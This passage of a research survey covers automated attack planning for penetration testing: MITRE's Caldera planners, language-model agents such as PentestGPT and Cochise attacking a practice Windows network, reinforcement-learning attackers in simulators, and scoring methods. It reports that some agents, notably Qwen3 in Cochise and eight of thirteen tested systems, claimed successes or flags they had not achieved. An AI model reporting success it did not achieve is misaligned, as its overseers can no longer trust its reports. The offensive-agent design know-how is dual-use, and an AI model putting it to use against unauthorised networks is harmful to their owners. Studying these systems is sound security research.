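4. It repeated this with other invented networks and carried out the action with the most votes.

It then observed the result and started again. Like a belief state, the invented networks represent what might be true, but the planner needs only a sample of them.

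The score of a plan with actions *a*₁ to *aₙ* is the sum of *R*(*aᵢ*)/*i*, where *R* is a fixed reward for each type of action. Dividing by the position *i* makes later rewards count for less. In *CALDERA*, Applebaum and Miller (2017) give rewards of 100 for copying data out, 50 for obtaining credentials and 1 for most other actions. A plan that obtains credentials, takes one minor action and then copies data out scores 50 + 1/2 + 100/3, or about 83.8. The same plan without the credentials step scores 1 + 100/2 = 51, so the planner would start on the longer plan. The score does not account for the chance that an action fails, and each type of action earns the same reward on every machine.

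In simulation, the voting planner did better than both a strategy that tried actions in a fixed order and a greedy strategy that made no plans. However, its invented networks took a long time to create and became less accurate the more guesswork they involved. MITRE therefore tried a version that added only small guesses to the known facts, such as who might administer a machine it had already found. This version performed significantly better than the original. *Analysis of automated adversary emulation techniques* (Applebaum, Miller and colleagues, 2017) presents the full comparison, which Miller and colleagues summarise without figures. The results support looking ahead over reacting, at least on networks that behave like MITRE's simulation.

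### Why MITRE alternated planning and acting

Miller and colleagues argue that an attacker cannot plan for every outcome because some outcomes involve things the attacker has never heard of. They call this unbounded uncertainty. Whether a machine has a particular vulnerability is a bounded question, since a plan can allow for both possible answers. The result of searching a machine for stored credentials is unbounded, since the attacker may find none, some that work immediately, or some for accounts the attacker didn't know existed.

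Miller and colleagues say that a planner can list broad types of outcome for a credential search, but it then loses the connection to the particular accounts and machines that its later steps need. In the building example, the search is like opening a drawer and finding a key labelled with the name of a room that was not on the visitor's plan. The visitor could not have given that room a probability beforehand. A planner could allow for "a key to some other room", but could not work out where it would lead.

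When the network is only partly known, the definition of the planning problem changes. The full problem has a set *P* of facts that may be true or false. At time *i*, the attacker knows of only a subset *Fᵢ* of them, and may not know whether those are true. For instance, discovering an account raises the question of whether it belongs to an administrator. Since *P* is not available in advance, the attacker must choose the best action now, observe the result, and choose again.

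The argument is weaker if the network's owner gives the planner a list of accounts and machines, because the list bounds the uncertainty. MITRE wanted defenders to be able to run a test without supplying such a list.

### The planner inside Caldera

Caldera began with a finite-state machine. Applebaum and Miller say that it worked in tests at MITRE but was hard to extend, because every new technique had to go into the fixed scheme. It was also predictable, which made it easy for defenders to spot. Applebaum and Miller replaced the scheme with actions that have preconditions and effects, and a loop that replans after each action.

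Neither of the simulated planners was fast enough for Caldera's detailed model, which had 15 main types of object, some with more than a dozen properties. Caldera instead used a simple search that tries possible sequences of actions up to a fixed length, scores them, and carries out the first action of the best sequence. To save time, the search considers each action only once, and if two actions have the same effects, it considers only one.

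Caldera's planner uses a placeholder for machines it has not yet discovered. When it evaluates an action that would list the machines on a network, it assumes the action will reveal one new machine and continues planning from there. After carrying out the action, Caldera replaces the placeholder in its records with the real machines. This lets the planner account for the usefulness of looking for machines without guessing how many there are.

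Miller and colleagues report that Caldera fully compromised their laboratory networks with this method and was easier to vary and extend than the finite-state machine, though they had not run rigorous trials. They recommend the method only for smaller problems because the number of sequences grows rapidly with sequence length and model size. The planner also takes rewarding actions as soon as it can, so it is poorly suited to reaching one particular machine, or to an attacker who prefers to gain access everywhere before doing anything conspicuous.

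Later versions of Caldera come with simpler planners. The default, called atomic, follows the order of actions in a profile that the user selects, and runs each action when the facts it needs are available. Another, called batch, runs all available actions together. With the default planner, the user makes many of the choices that MITRE's research planners were meant to automate. *A Data Driven Comparison of Open Source Adversary Emulation Tools*, updated in May 2025 by the security vendor Picus Security, likewise says that users must plan and select what Caldera will run. A poor result from Caldera, such as in a comparison with Incalmo, is therefore not necessarily evidence against planners that search ahead.

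### Probabilities compared with replanning

Probabilities let a planner weigh the benefit of information against the time and risk of detection involved in getting it. Caldera's score doesn't make this comparison. It rewards types of action, so a scan scores well only if someone has given it a high reward or if it leads to an action that has one. The score subtracts nothing for time or risk of detection. A POMDP policy can also stop when no remaining action is worth the time and risk, whereas Applebaum and Miller describe Caldera as stopping when it has exhausted its toolkit.

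Replanning works better than a policy computed in advance when the attack finds something the model did not include. If it finds a new machine, for example, a replanning system can add the machine to its facts and continue, while the policy has no action for it. Replanning also needs no initial belief. These advantages matter a great deal in practice when imitating an outsider, who has neither last month's test results nor a list of accounts.

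A planner can account for uncertainty in advance and also replan as it learns more. MITRE's early planners guessed at the unknown parts of the network, using probabilities in the later version, and replanned after every action. A POMDP planner could also rebuild its model after an unexpected discovery, but it would have to solve the new problem before continuing. None of these papers tests a POMDP planner directly against one of MITRE's. Sarraute and colleagues assumed a known network layout and measured expected reward, while Miller and colleagues wanted a system that didn't need the layout in advance.

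Neither method accounts for defenders who respond. Sarraute and colleagues concede that the equation in their title fails in general, partly because an administrator who fights back turns the problem into a game. MITRE's formal model assumes that only the attacker changes facts about the network. When a defender disconnects a machine, the system can replan afterwards if it notices, but the planner will not have anticipated the change.

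There is also still little evidence from working systems. *HARMer* (2020) and *Bounty Hunter* (2025) make similar criticisms of this, and *Bounty Hunter* adds that many attack planners apply only to very specific scenarios. Caldera is a partial exception because it carried out its plans, though its 2018 results come from laboratory networks.

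## Language models as planners

Classical planners and POMDP solvers choose from a predefined set of actions. A language model instead writes the next step itself, based on a goal in ordinary language and a record of what has happened so far. The record takes the place of a formal state, and any step the model can describe in words is a possible action.

This helps with discoveries that nobody could have listed beforehand, such as the key labelled with the name of an unknown room. A language model can read the label and propose looking for that room without anyone adding the room to a formal description.

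The drawback is that a language model's plans are not guaranteed to be consistent. Unlike a classical planner, a language model may propose going through the locked door before finding the key. It may also propose different steps on two attempts at the same target. Andreas Happe, a researcher at TU Wien who builds such systems, writes in netidee's *How We Got Here?* (2026) that a system with one perfect run in ten is not much use to a professional tester.

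*PentestEval* (2025), a benchmark with 12 attack scenarios, offers an explanation for some of the ordering mistakes. In their written reasoning, the models usually settled on a general intention, judged each weakness separately by its potential effect, and then ranked the weaknesses by how well those effects suited the intention. In one scenario, an attacker had to gain access through one weakness before another was of any use, which human experts recognised but the model overlooked. Judging weaknesses separately leaves out such dependencies, which a formal model would store as preconditions.

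### Records of what has been done and what remains

A language model keeps nothing between calls, so the scaffold has to send it the relevant history each time. The model's context window, the amount of text it can read at once, is limited. Designers have tried several kinds of record, which differ in what they store and who can change it.

The simplest design is a plain history. The scaffold adds every action and its output to the end of the text, and the model reads all of it before choosing the next action. Nobody edits the text, so it keeps every detail until the context window is full. Agents that follow the common ReAct pattern (short for "reasoning and acting") work this way. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews the designs of language-model penetration testers and points out that in some of them this growing text is the system's only plan.

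Plain session histories worked badly with early models. *PentestGPT* (2023) explains that GPT-4 could then read about 8,000 tokens, or roughly 6,000 words, and that trimming a session to fit removed results the model needed later. The models also tended to pursue whatever the latest messages were about, and seldom switched targets before exhausting the current one. Longer context windows have reduced the loss of old results more than the focus on recent messages, since a model can still neglect an old result that is in its window.

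The model, or a second model assigned to the job, periodically rewrites a summary of the attack's state in a few paragraphs. This keeps the context window from filling up and the overall position in view. Happe's first agent let GPT-3.5 explore a single Linux machine, and it often fixated on one approach. A later version used GPT-4 Turbo and had the model summarise its progress from time to time. According to netidee, this version almost matched a professional tester's success rate on a benchmark of gaining administrator privileges. But a summary may omit a detail that looks unimportant at the time, such as a username, leaving later steps without access to it.

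PentestGPT introduced the task tree to this field. For the visitor to the building, a task tree might look like this:

```
1. Reach the archive
   1.1 Try the archive door      done: locked
   1.2 Find the key
       1.2.1 Search the kitchen  done: nothing there
       1.2.2 Search the office   to do
```

PentestGPT divides the work among three modules, each based on a language model. The first summarizes the output of the last step, the second uses that summary to update the task tree and select the next task, and the third turns the task into instructions for a person to carry out. The tree keeps track of unfinished tasks, so the model can return to them after failing at another. Happe reports that PentestGPT scored 228% better than GPT-3.5 alone and came 24th of 248 teams in a hacking competition. Because a person and a model worked together, these results show that the tree was useful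 but not that the model could have managed alone.

The model also writes the tree, and no other part of the system checks that the tree is correct. *Guided Reasoning in LLM-Driven Penetration Testing Using Structured Attack Trees* (2025) tested this design with models such as Gemini 1.5 and reports a typical failure, in which the model repeatedly asked the user for a scan whose results it already had instead of moving on through the tree. The paper's own system avoided this by using a tree that people had fixed in advance.

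Another limitation is that each task in a tree belongs to only one branch. If the key from the office also opens the cellar, the visitor has to copy that fact into the cellar's branch or risk missing it. In a task graph, a task can have several prerequisites and lead to several other tasks. VulnBot, as Peng and colleagues describe it, goes through reconnaissance, scanning and exploitation in that order and keeps a task graph for each phase. An arrow from one task to another means the second depends on the first. The arrows never form a loop, so there is always at least one order in which every task comes after the tasks it depends on. A planning model draws up each graph and revises it as results come in. The graph prevents the system from starting a task before its prerequisites are complete.

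This graph resembles a classical plan, but the guarantee is weaker because a language model determines where the arrows go. If the model omits an arrow, the software will still follow the faulty graph exactly. Peng and colleagues warn that invented facts can also introduce errors into a graph. They cite another graph-based system, PTfusion, which sometimes kept repeating the same check after a tool failed because its graph recorded too few of its past actions.

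AutoPT uses a finite-state machine that mainly tracks which of five stages the attack has reached: scanning, selecting, reconnaissance, exploitation or checking. The designers choose the stages and the permitted moves between them. Language-model agents do the work within each stage, and the outcome determines whether the system continues or returns to an earlier stage. This structure stops the model from skipping stages or wandering between them, but it also makes the system less flexible, a drawback shared by Caldera's original finite-state machine.

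### One agent or several

A designer also has to decide whether one model should do everything. Peng and colleagues count something as a separate agent if it has its own role and context window and the authority to make decisions. A single agent plans, acts and reads the results in one window, while a multi-agent system typically has a planner, one or more executors and often a summariser.

Dividing the work between a planner and executors keeps long tool outputs out of the planner's context window and lets each executor read only what concerns its own task. But the agents have to share their findings through messages, which may leave something out. A single agent avoids these losses, but it must follow the overall plan while dealing with error messages and pages of raw output.

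Multi-agent systems also differ in how they choose which agent acts next. ARACNE uses a fixed order in which a planner sets a task, an interpreter turns it into commands, the core agent runs them, and a summariser reports back. In PTfusion, a master agent chooses between an agent that gathers information and one that attacks. The fixed order is more predictable, but an early error may pass through every later stage unless something catches it. The master agent can adapt to what happens, but its mistakes affect the whole system.

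### Fifteen systems on the same challenges

Most researchers test a new system on targets they chose themselves, so it is hard to tell which of these designs works best. Peng and colleagues therefore ran 13 open-source systems and two general coding agents on the same challenges, with the same model, DeepSeek-Chat-v3.2. They took the challenges from a set made by the security company XBOW, partly to reduce the chance that models had seen them in training. The challenges are capture-the-flag exercises, in which a system proves it has succeeded by finding hidden text called a flag.

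The experiments used more than 10 billion tokens and cost over $2,500. More than 15 researchers spent four months reading the roughly 1,500 records of the runs. In further tests, they changed the model or removed a component.

Single agents did better than the literature suggests. Three were among the top six systems on the easy and medium challenges. On the hard challenges, single agents used more tokens per call than most multi-agent systems, as expected when everything goes into one context window. The coding agents, Kimi CLI and Claude Code, had only simple instructions and general tools, yet they scored 72 and 69, higher than most of the purpose-built systems. Wang and colleagues had also found that Claude Code outperformed the specialised systems they tested.

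These rankings don't isolate the effect of the number of agents, because the systems also differ in their memory, tools and instructions. Peng and colleagues attribute some of the poor multi-agent results to bad memory management. A well-built multi-agent system might still beat a well-built single agent. Specialised design may also help, since a purpose-built system called LuaN1aoAgent scored 83, well above both coding agents.

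The tests that removed one component are better evidence of that component's effect. Six of the systems could look up attack knowledge in a database. Three of them improved significantly without it, including LuaN1aoAgent, which rose from 83 to 90, and Cruiser, which rose from 42 to 57. In the records, the databases often returned material that did not match the target and led the agent towards the wrong kind of attack. They helped consistently only when they held tested code for specific known vulnerabilities. Having more tools made little difference. One system scored about the same with a reduced set because it wrote short programs to replace the missing tools, though this worked less well on hard challenges.

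Planning matters most when an attack has several dependent steps, and the systems did poorly on such attacks. On a challenge that required combining several vulnerabilities, only 16.67% of attempts completed the chain. The rest either missed some of the vulnerabilities or found them all but could not combine them. Peng and colleagues conclude that an explicit record of important findings helps in such cases, which gives some support to designs based on trees and graphs. Eight of the 13 systems also reported a false flag at least once, wrongly treating the task as finished. Switching to Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2 did not eliminate this problem.

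Even the hardest of these challenges is much smaller than a company network, so the study is good evidence that short attacks do not need an elaborate planner, but weaker evidence about attacks that last for hours and cross many machines.

### A planner and a worker on a Windows network

Happe and Cito (2025), in *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?*, tested that longer kind of attack with a system called Cochise. Its target was Game of Active Directory (GOAD), a public practice network with many deliberate weaknesses. GOAD has five Windows servers in three domains, with 30 user accounts and 3 service accounts. Software imitates the activity of ordinary users. Cochise starts with control of one Linux machine inside the network, a list of possible usernames and a standard list of common passwords, but no working credentials. It tries to take over as many accounts as possible, and ultimately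 the domains, with no human help.

Cochise has two parts, a planner that keeps a task tree and an executor that works on one task at a time. They repeat the following cycle:

1. The planner reads the current tree and the results of the last task, and writes a new version of the tree.
2. It selects one task and writes down the background information that the executor will need.
3. The executor issues commands on the Linux machine, reads the results and corrects its mistakes. It has at most ten rounds, and each command may run for ten minutes.
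4. The executor reports back to the planner, and the system discards the executor's memory.

The tree is the only lasting record of the attack, so a user can stop a run and resume it later from a saved tree. Each task starts with a fresh context window, which keeps the executor's context short and prevents one executor's confusion from carrying over to the next. But an executor has only the information the planner gives it. The planner often left out something essential, such as the stolen password data that a task was supposed to use, and the executor then had to search for it or obtain it again.

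The study compared five configurations. Four used a single model each. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 are ordinary models, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and the small open model Qwen3 are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The fifth used OpenAI's reasoning model o1 as the planner and GPT-4o as the executor.

To choose the number of runs, Happe and Cito tested each configuration until two runs in a row produced nothing new. No configuration needed more than six runs, so they gave every configuration six, each limited to two hours. They describe this method in *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (2026), a later report that helps others replicate the study.

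Professional penetration testers then examined the records and could repeat an attack to check it. They counted an account as compromised only if the system obtained its password in plain text or successfully used other stolen login data. They separately counted near misses, in which a trivial mistake made the attack fail, and leads, promising routes in the tree that the system never pursued.

The combination of o1 and GPT-4o did best, with an average of 1.83 compromised accounts per run. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 0.83, and the models without reasoning averaged 0.33. Over six runs, that is 11 accounts for the best combination and 2 for a model without reasoning. Qwen3 failed completely as a planner. It did not add the executor's results to its tree, and it regularly reported successes that had not happened.

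The most informative comparison is between GPT-4o alone and GPT-4o with o1 as its planner, because the executor is the same in both. The large difference suggests that poor planning limited GPT-4o when it worked alone. With o1 planning, the system succeeded even though 35.9% of the executor's commands were invalid, because the executor could often fix a command after reading the error message, and the planner could suggest another approach when the executor could not. Still, six runs per configuration is a small sample, and 1.83 accounts out of 33 is a modest result. Cochise also tended to spend long periods on one unproductive task.

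Most of the cost came from planning. In an average run with o1, the planner wrote about 276,000 tokens and the executor about 39,000, and o1 was also the more expensive model. The six runs cost between $9.30 and $35.68 and averaged $23.28, while a run with DeepSeek-V3 cost $0.26. The software's project page, *cochise* by andreashappe, lists a cost of around $2 an hour for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Happe and Cito give $17.56 as the cost of each compromised account with o1, which appears to be the average of the cost per account in each of the six runs. Dividing the total cost by the 11 accounts gives about $12.70. They consider these costs competitive with human testers, who cost $53 to $300 an hour. The hourly rate is competitive, but the study had no human testers attack the same network, so it did not measure how much a person would have found in the same two hours.

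### The same network a year later

The 2025 results are already out of date. *Cochise* (Happe and Cito, 2026) describes a new version of the system, only 630 lines long, and tests it with newer models. The planner still uses a task tree, and the executor still keeps no memory between tasks. Both can add findings and compromised accounts to a separate knowledge store. Keeping important details outside the tree may reduce the information lost between planner and executor, but the paper does not test the store's effect.

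The table compares the best 2025 configuration with the two newer models, each run five times. The hourly figures for 2025 are based on an average run length of slightly under two hours.

| Model | Accounts per hour | Cost per hour | Cost per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 with GPT-4o (2025) | 0.95 | $12.09 | $17.56 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (2026) | 15.77 | $1.75 | $0.11 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (2026) | 37.75 | $21.35 | $0.74 |

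Both newer models took over at least one domain in every run and all three domains in three runs out of five. Opus worked more than twice as fast as Gemini on average, but each account cost nearly seven times as much. Speed varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of about 20 accounts per hour for Opus. Gemini had been less successful shortly before. In April 2026, Happe wrote in netidee's *LLM Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) that a recent version of Cochise using Gemini reliably took over one or two of the domains for less than two euros.

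The number of accounts exaggerates the improvement in planning. An attacker who controls the server that manages a domain can obtain the credentials of all the users stored there, so a single success may add many accounts. The number of domains is a steadier measure, and it also shows a large improvement. However, the software changed along with the models, and newer models could have learned about GOAD in training because it is public. It is therefore unclear from this comparison how much of the gain came from better planning by the models.

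Happe and Cito also tried mini-SWE-agent, a very simple coding agent with no separate planner and no means of managing a long attack. In pilot runs it broke into GOAD but did not progress to a multi-stage compromise. They treat this as an observation about one agent and one model at one time, and expect tasks to require less scaffolding as models improve. GOAD will be of limited use for testing this expectation, because some systems often capture all three of its domains, which leaves little room to measure further progress.

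A scaffold may be worth keeping for other reasons. Happe and Cito argue that it can help smaller models, which some organisations prefer for privacy or cost. Because the planner assigns work as separate tasks, researchers can see how much of the budget went on replanning or recovering from errors. The scaffold can also block an action or ask a person to approve it. Cochise runs on a separate computer outside the test network, so the model cannot alter the program that controls it or the record of its actions.

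## Learned policies and language models compared in simulated networks

An attacker's policy can also be learned through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in an environment, receives a reward after each one, and changes its policy so that actions leading to high rewards become more likely. It repeats this over many episodes, each a complete run from a starting state. The program only needs an environment to practise in, not the known probabilities that a POMDP solver uses to calculate its policy.

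The policy is usually a neural network that takes in the current observation and returns a probability for each action. Training adjusts the network's weights *θ* to increase the expected total reward,

*J*(*θ*) = E[ Σₜ *γᵗrₜ* ]

where *rₜ* is the reward at step *t* and *γ* is the discount factor. The usual training method is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). For each action taken, PPO estimates an advantage *A*, which is how much better the action turned out than the policy's usual result in that situation. It then adjusts the weights to increase

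min( *ρA*, clip(*ρ*, 1 − *ε*, 1 + *ε*) *A* )

where *ρ* is the action's new probability divided by its old one, and "clip" limits *ρ* to the range shown. If *A* is positive and *ε* is 0.2, making the action more than 1.2 times as likely as before adds nothing to this quantity. The limit stops a few lucky episodes from changing the policy too much.

Choosing the reward is difficult. If the visitor to the four rooms is rewarded only for reaching the archive, random wandering will rarely earn the reward, and the visitor will have little to learn from. A small reward for every room entered gives more guidance, but the visitor may then just walk back and forth to collect more rewards.

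### What CAGE 4 represents

Training a policy on a real network would take too long. A policy may need 20,000 episodes of 500 steps, which would take about 116 days at one second per step. In *The MAL Simulator*, Nyberg, Berglund and colleagues (2026) describe building a realistic test network of emulated machines. They found it too slow to train on, so they wrote a simulator.

CybORG is the most used simulator in this field. Its simulation mode replaces real machines with objects whose variables record each machine's state, according to *Towards Production-Worthy Simulation for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (2025). Actions have preconditions and effects, as in classical planning.

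CybORG's best-known scenario is CAGE 4, which comes from TTCP, a defence research partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US. TTCP's *CAGE Challenge 4* describes a military network divided into security zones, each with a random number of user machines (3 to 10) and servers (1 to 6). Five defending agents can investigate machines, set up decoys, block traffic, remove malicious programs or restore a machine to a clean state. Simulated users do their work, occasionally set off false alarms, and sometimes let the attacker in by opening a phishing email. The attacker starts on a machine in a contractor's undefended network. The defenders usually lose 1 to 10 points, depending on the zone and the current mission, when a user cannot work or the attacker disrupts a machine.

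In *Exploring the Efficacy of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, Kiely, Ahiskali and colleagues say they designed CAGE 4 to test teams of learned defenders. Its default attacker is a simple finite-state machine that draws each action from a fixed table of probabilities. Researchers who study attackers replace this attacker with their own.

CAGE 4 leaves out most of the technical work of an attack, so an attacker has to know when to use an exploit but not how to make one work. An exploit is a single action that takes four steps and sometimes fails. Gaining administrator privileges on a captured machine is also a single action. It takes two steps, and TTCP lists no chance of failure for it. ChainReactor had to search real cloud machines for a way to gain these privileges, and usually found none.

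Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, found that the simulator silently discards any action sent to an agent that is still carrying out its previous one. The stock attacker's program allows for this, and a policy trained in the simulator can adapt to it. But a language model that has never practised there may waste many of its actions unless its scaffold makes it wait for each action to finish.

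### A language model, a learned policy and a hybrid

*A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness* (Shaikh, Bastian and Shah, May 2026) compared three kinds of attacker in CAGE 4. The paper is concerned with AI-enabled security products that respond to attacks automatically, but the defender in its tests was a research system, H-MARL Expert, which consists of five learned agents. When one of them detects malicious files on a machine, a fixed rule switches that agent from investigating the machine to restoring it.

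The first kind of attacker was a language model that chose every action itself, with no training in the simulator. The 14 models tested had 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. The second was a policy trained with PPO. The third was a hybrid, in which a language model picked an action type, a target and a level of risk every 20 steps or after a failed action, and a PPO policy chose the action at every step.

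The reward included the defenders' losses, bonuses for progress, and small penalties for actions attempted out of order. The hybrid's policy also gained 1 point when it followed the language model's plan and lost 0.3 when it did not. Some hybrids also used Reflexion, a method in which the language model writes notes on each episode and reads them before the next.

An episode counted as a success if the attacker captured at least one machine through its own exploits. The table includes the four best language models and Qwen3-1.7B, which was also one of the planners.

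| Attacker | Successful episodes, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B with a learned policy | 200 |
| The same with Reflexion | 199 |
| Foundation-Sec-8B with a learned policy | 188 |
| The same with Reflexion | 182 |
| QwQ-32B alone | 60 |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B alone | 26 |
| Foundation-Sec-8B alone | 13 |
| DeepHat-7B alone | 8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B alone | 2 |
| Learned policy alone | 0 |

Eight of the 14 language models never succeeded. Foundation-Sec and DeepHat, both trained on security material, attempted thousands of attack actions but achieved little. Reflexion made no clear difference. The hybrid based on Qwen3 made far fewer attack attempts with it, but the one based on Foundation-Sec made more.

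The learned policy alone repeated the same scanning action at almost every step. Shaikh, Bastian and Shah designed the reward for the hybrid and did not adjust it for a policy working alone, which they acknowledge influenced the outcome. The result of zero is therefore weak evidence about what a learned policy can do.

It is unclear how much the language model contributed to the hybrids' success. Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, succeeded in 1% of episodes alone, yet the hybrid that used it as a planner never failed. The policy may have only needed something to name the next stage of the attack, which a fixed rule written by a person could also do, but the researchers did not test such a rule. A filter also helped the policy by removing every action without a valid target, and the paper describes this filter only for the learned part of the system.

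### Two designs in three settings

Later results from the same group suggest that the learned policy's failure was not inherent. In *No One Architecture Fits All*, Shaikh, Sinha and colleagues (2026) gave learned attackers a different reward and a two-level design. Against H-MARL Expert, these attackers disrupted at least one machine, which is harder than capturing one, in up to 78.5% of CAGE 4 episodes.

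In the two-level design, a planner reads a summary of the network and sets a subgoal consisting of a tactic, a target zone and a level of risk. An executor then chooses an action from the simulator's fixed set at every step. The planner and executor are either both learned policies or both language models, unlike in the hybrid. The policies were trained with PPO, but the language models had no training for the task.

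Three of the six configurations used learned policies and differed in when the planner set a new subgoal: every ten steps, sooner than that if the defender did something notable, or whenever a learned estimate indicated that replanning was worthwhile. The other three used language models and replanned every ten steps. One of these used gpt-oss-120b as planner and the smaller gpt-oss-20b as executor, and the other two used a version of Foundation-Sec or DeepHat in both roles.

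Besides CAGE 4, the researchers used two networks in Cyberwheel, a simulator from Oak Ridge National Laboratory. One had 100 machines and 100 steps per episode, and the other had 1,010 machines and 150 steps. Learned defenders protected both networks. Each configuration played 200 episodes in each setting, 3,600 in total.

The table shows the percentage of episodes in which the attacker disrupted at least one machine and, in brackets, the percentage in which it gained administrator privileges on at least one.

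| Configuration | CAGE 4 | Cyberwheel, 100 machines | Cyberwheel, 1,010 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, every ten steps | 68.5 (76.5) | 81.0 (89.0) | 0.0 (3.5) |
| Learned, early after defender events | 72.0 (81.0) | 62.5 (65.5) | 0.0 (0.0) |
| Learned, learned timing | 78.5 (81.5) | 51.0 (60.0) | 0.0 (0.0) |
| gpt-oss | 2.0 (100.0) | 33.5 (55.0) | 19.5 (44.5) |
| Foundation-Sec | 18.0 (96.0) | 50.5 (85.0) | 55.0 (91.0) |
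| DeepHat | 0.0 (20.0) | 0.0 (0.0) | 0.0 (0.0) |

A learned attacker performed best in CAGE 4 and on the smaller Cyberwheel network, but on the larger Cyberwheel network no learned attacker disrupted anything, while Foundation-Sec succeeded in more than half of its episodes. With 200 episodes, each percentage has a standard error below four points, so random variation between episodes does not explain these changes in ranking. It could easily explain the half-point gap between Foundation-Sec and the weakest learned attacker on the smaller Cyberwheel network.

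The attackers also failed at different stages. In all 18 combinations of configuration and setting, the attacker captured a machine in every episode. On the largest network, the learned attackers almost never gained administrator privileges after that. In CAGE 4, gpt-oss gained them every time but rarely disrupted anything.

### Why the ranking changed

Shaikh and colleagues suggest using a learned policy when the reward gives frequent guidance, and a language model when the network is large and gaining administrator privileges requires knowledge that the reward does not provide. The rewards they describe do not fit this advice well. In CAGE 4, where the learned attackers did well, the early stages of an attack earned nothing until they led to some disruption. In Cyberwheel, each stage earned points, including 20 for gaining administrator privileges and 50 for disrupting a machine.

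The rewards suggest another explanation, which the study does not test. Cyberwheel also gave points for discovering machines, and a network of 1,010 machines has many to discover. The learned attackers found between 21 and 50 per episode on average. They may have settled for this reward, as the policy in the May study settled for scanning. The two Cyberwheel networks also differ in more than size, because on the larger one the attacker cannot leave the part where it starts.

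The timing of replanning seems to matter, but its effect reverses between CAGE 4 and the smaller Cyberwheel network. The researchers trained a separate policy for each schedule, and luck in training can cause large differences between policies. When Rice and colleagues trained the same CAGE 4 defender three times with different random seeds, its average score ranged from −317 to −190.

In a further test on CAGE 4, Shaikh and colleagues scrambled the learned planner's subgoals. The executor took exactly the same number of each type of action as before, so it had learned to act without using the subgoals. The CAGE 4 scores are therefore evidence that the executor was well trained, but they do not show that dividing an attacker into two levels helps. The same test on the May hybrid could have shown whether the policy still needed the language model's advice after training.

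Rice and colleagues reviewed five sets of published CAGE 4 results. They credit this study for defining success clearly and separately from the reward, and for recomputing the results from its logs, but point out that it does not report its random seeds or the exact version of H-MARL it used.

The two studies also report different results for language models in CAGE 4. Foundation-Sec captured a machine in 6.5% of episodes in the May study and in all of them in the later one. The later version was a reasoning model with a separate planner, and it could control up to six attacking agents instead of one. The later count may also include machines that the attacker did not have to exploit, such as the one it starts on. A language model's low score in either study may reflect its scaffold as much as the model. All the models were small compared with the leading commercial ones, so the studies do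 not show that learned policies plan better than language models in general.

### A language model trained by reward

Reinforcement learning can also train the language model itself. *Trident* (Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter planning model in CAGE 4 and Cyberwheel. The model writes a strategy once instead of choosing each action. A second model turns the strategy into a program, which controls the attacker for a whole episode. The episode's result determines the reward, which is used to update only the planning model.

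Masukawa and colleagues measured how much further each attacker lowered the defender's score than the simulator's standard attacker did. Across four CAGE 4 defenders, the average drop was 628% for the trained model, 183% for the same model without training, and 36% for a PPO policy. The order of the attackers again depended on the simulator, as the PPO policy did slightly better than the trained model in Cyberwheel. There, the defender's score fell from 4,575 to −66 against the PPO policy, 36 against the trained model, and 2,108 against the untrained model.

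The defender's score is an imperfect measure of an attack. Rice and colleagues found that CAGE 4 deducts a point for every restoration a defender orders, a penalty missing from the challenge's published reward tables. This penalty made up 41.4% of one defender's losses against the stock attacker, so an attacker can look stronger just by provoking more restorations. It cannot explain the trained model's largest effects, because five defenders that wait for each five-step restoration to finish can lose at most 500 points this way in an episode, and one defender lost more than 2,000. But it could account for much of the difference between weaker attackers.

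### What a shared set of actions isolates

Giving every attacker the same simple actions makes planning easier to study. On a real network, an attacker might fail because it chose the wrong target or because it got a command wrong. Command errors hardly ever occur in CAGE 4, so most differences between attackers come from which actions they choose and when. The comparison is still uneven, because the learned policies were trained in the same simulator, while the language models were used without any training in it.

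This practice may help much less in other environments. Saika, Du and Piplai (2026), in *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, trained an attacker in Cyberwheel and moved it to another simulator, NetSecGame, using hand-written rules to translate observations and actions. Its success rate fell from 99.1% to 47.4%. With a learned translation, the rates were 60.5% in Cyberwheel and 45.2% in NetSecGame, so the gap narrowed mostly because the attacker did worse in Cyberwheel. In a third simulator, CyberBattleSim, the attacker never succeeded with the hand-written rules alone, but succeeded 20 times out of 20 when the learned translation was added.

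Learned policies can handle smaller changes to a network. Nyberg and colleagues trained an attacker on varied versions of one simulated network, and it reached its targets at lower cost than simple search methods, even on versions not used in training. A company could use such a policy if it had an accurate simulation of its own network, though building one takes much of the same work as describing the network to a classical planner.

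Real machines add difficulties that choosing actions in a simulator cannot test. Saika and colleagues list exploits that do not match the installed version, results that arrive late or only indirectly, and services that behave differently from one attempt to the next. They left full tests on emulated machines for later. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) notes that most studies using such simulators never test their agents outside them. *A Multiagent CyberBattleSim for RL Cyber Operation Agents* (2023) reports that in an early CybORG experiment, about a third of the attempts to move trained agents to virtual machines failed, although the network had only three machines.

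## How a run is scored

A simulator records the state of every machine, so it can report exactly when an attacker captures one. On real machines, evaluators have to decide what counts as success and what evidence they will accept, and these choices can double a system's score.

### Subtasks, milestones and end-to-end success

An evaluator can give credit for each subtask a system performs, for each milestone it reaches, or only for achieving the final goal, which is called end-to-end success. In the example of the visitor to the four rooms, searching the office is a subtask, and the visitor completes it whether or not they find the key. Holding the key is a milestone, which an observer can check. The final goal is to be in the archive.

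Subtask credit is the easiest to earn. When *PentestEval* tested how well nine language models write exploits, 69% of the exploits ran without syntax errors on average, but only 26% had the intended effect. The gap may be wider, because the paper does not make clear whether the 26% is a share of all the exploits or only of those that ran.

Milestones avoid this problem if the evaluator requires proof of an effect on the target. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Assistant to Agent*, did so for 20 tasks, each with one publicly known vulnerability. They read the record of every run and counted a milestone only if the system had really reached the state it described. Repeated attempts and unsupported claims earned nothing. A run's progress is then

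progress = milestones reached / milestones in the task

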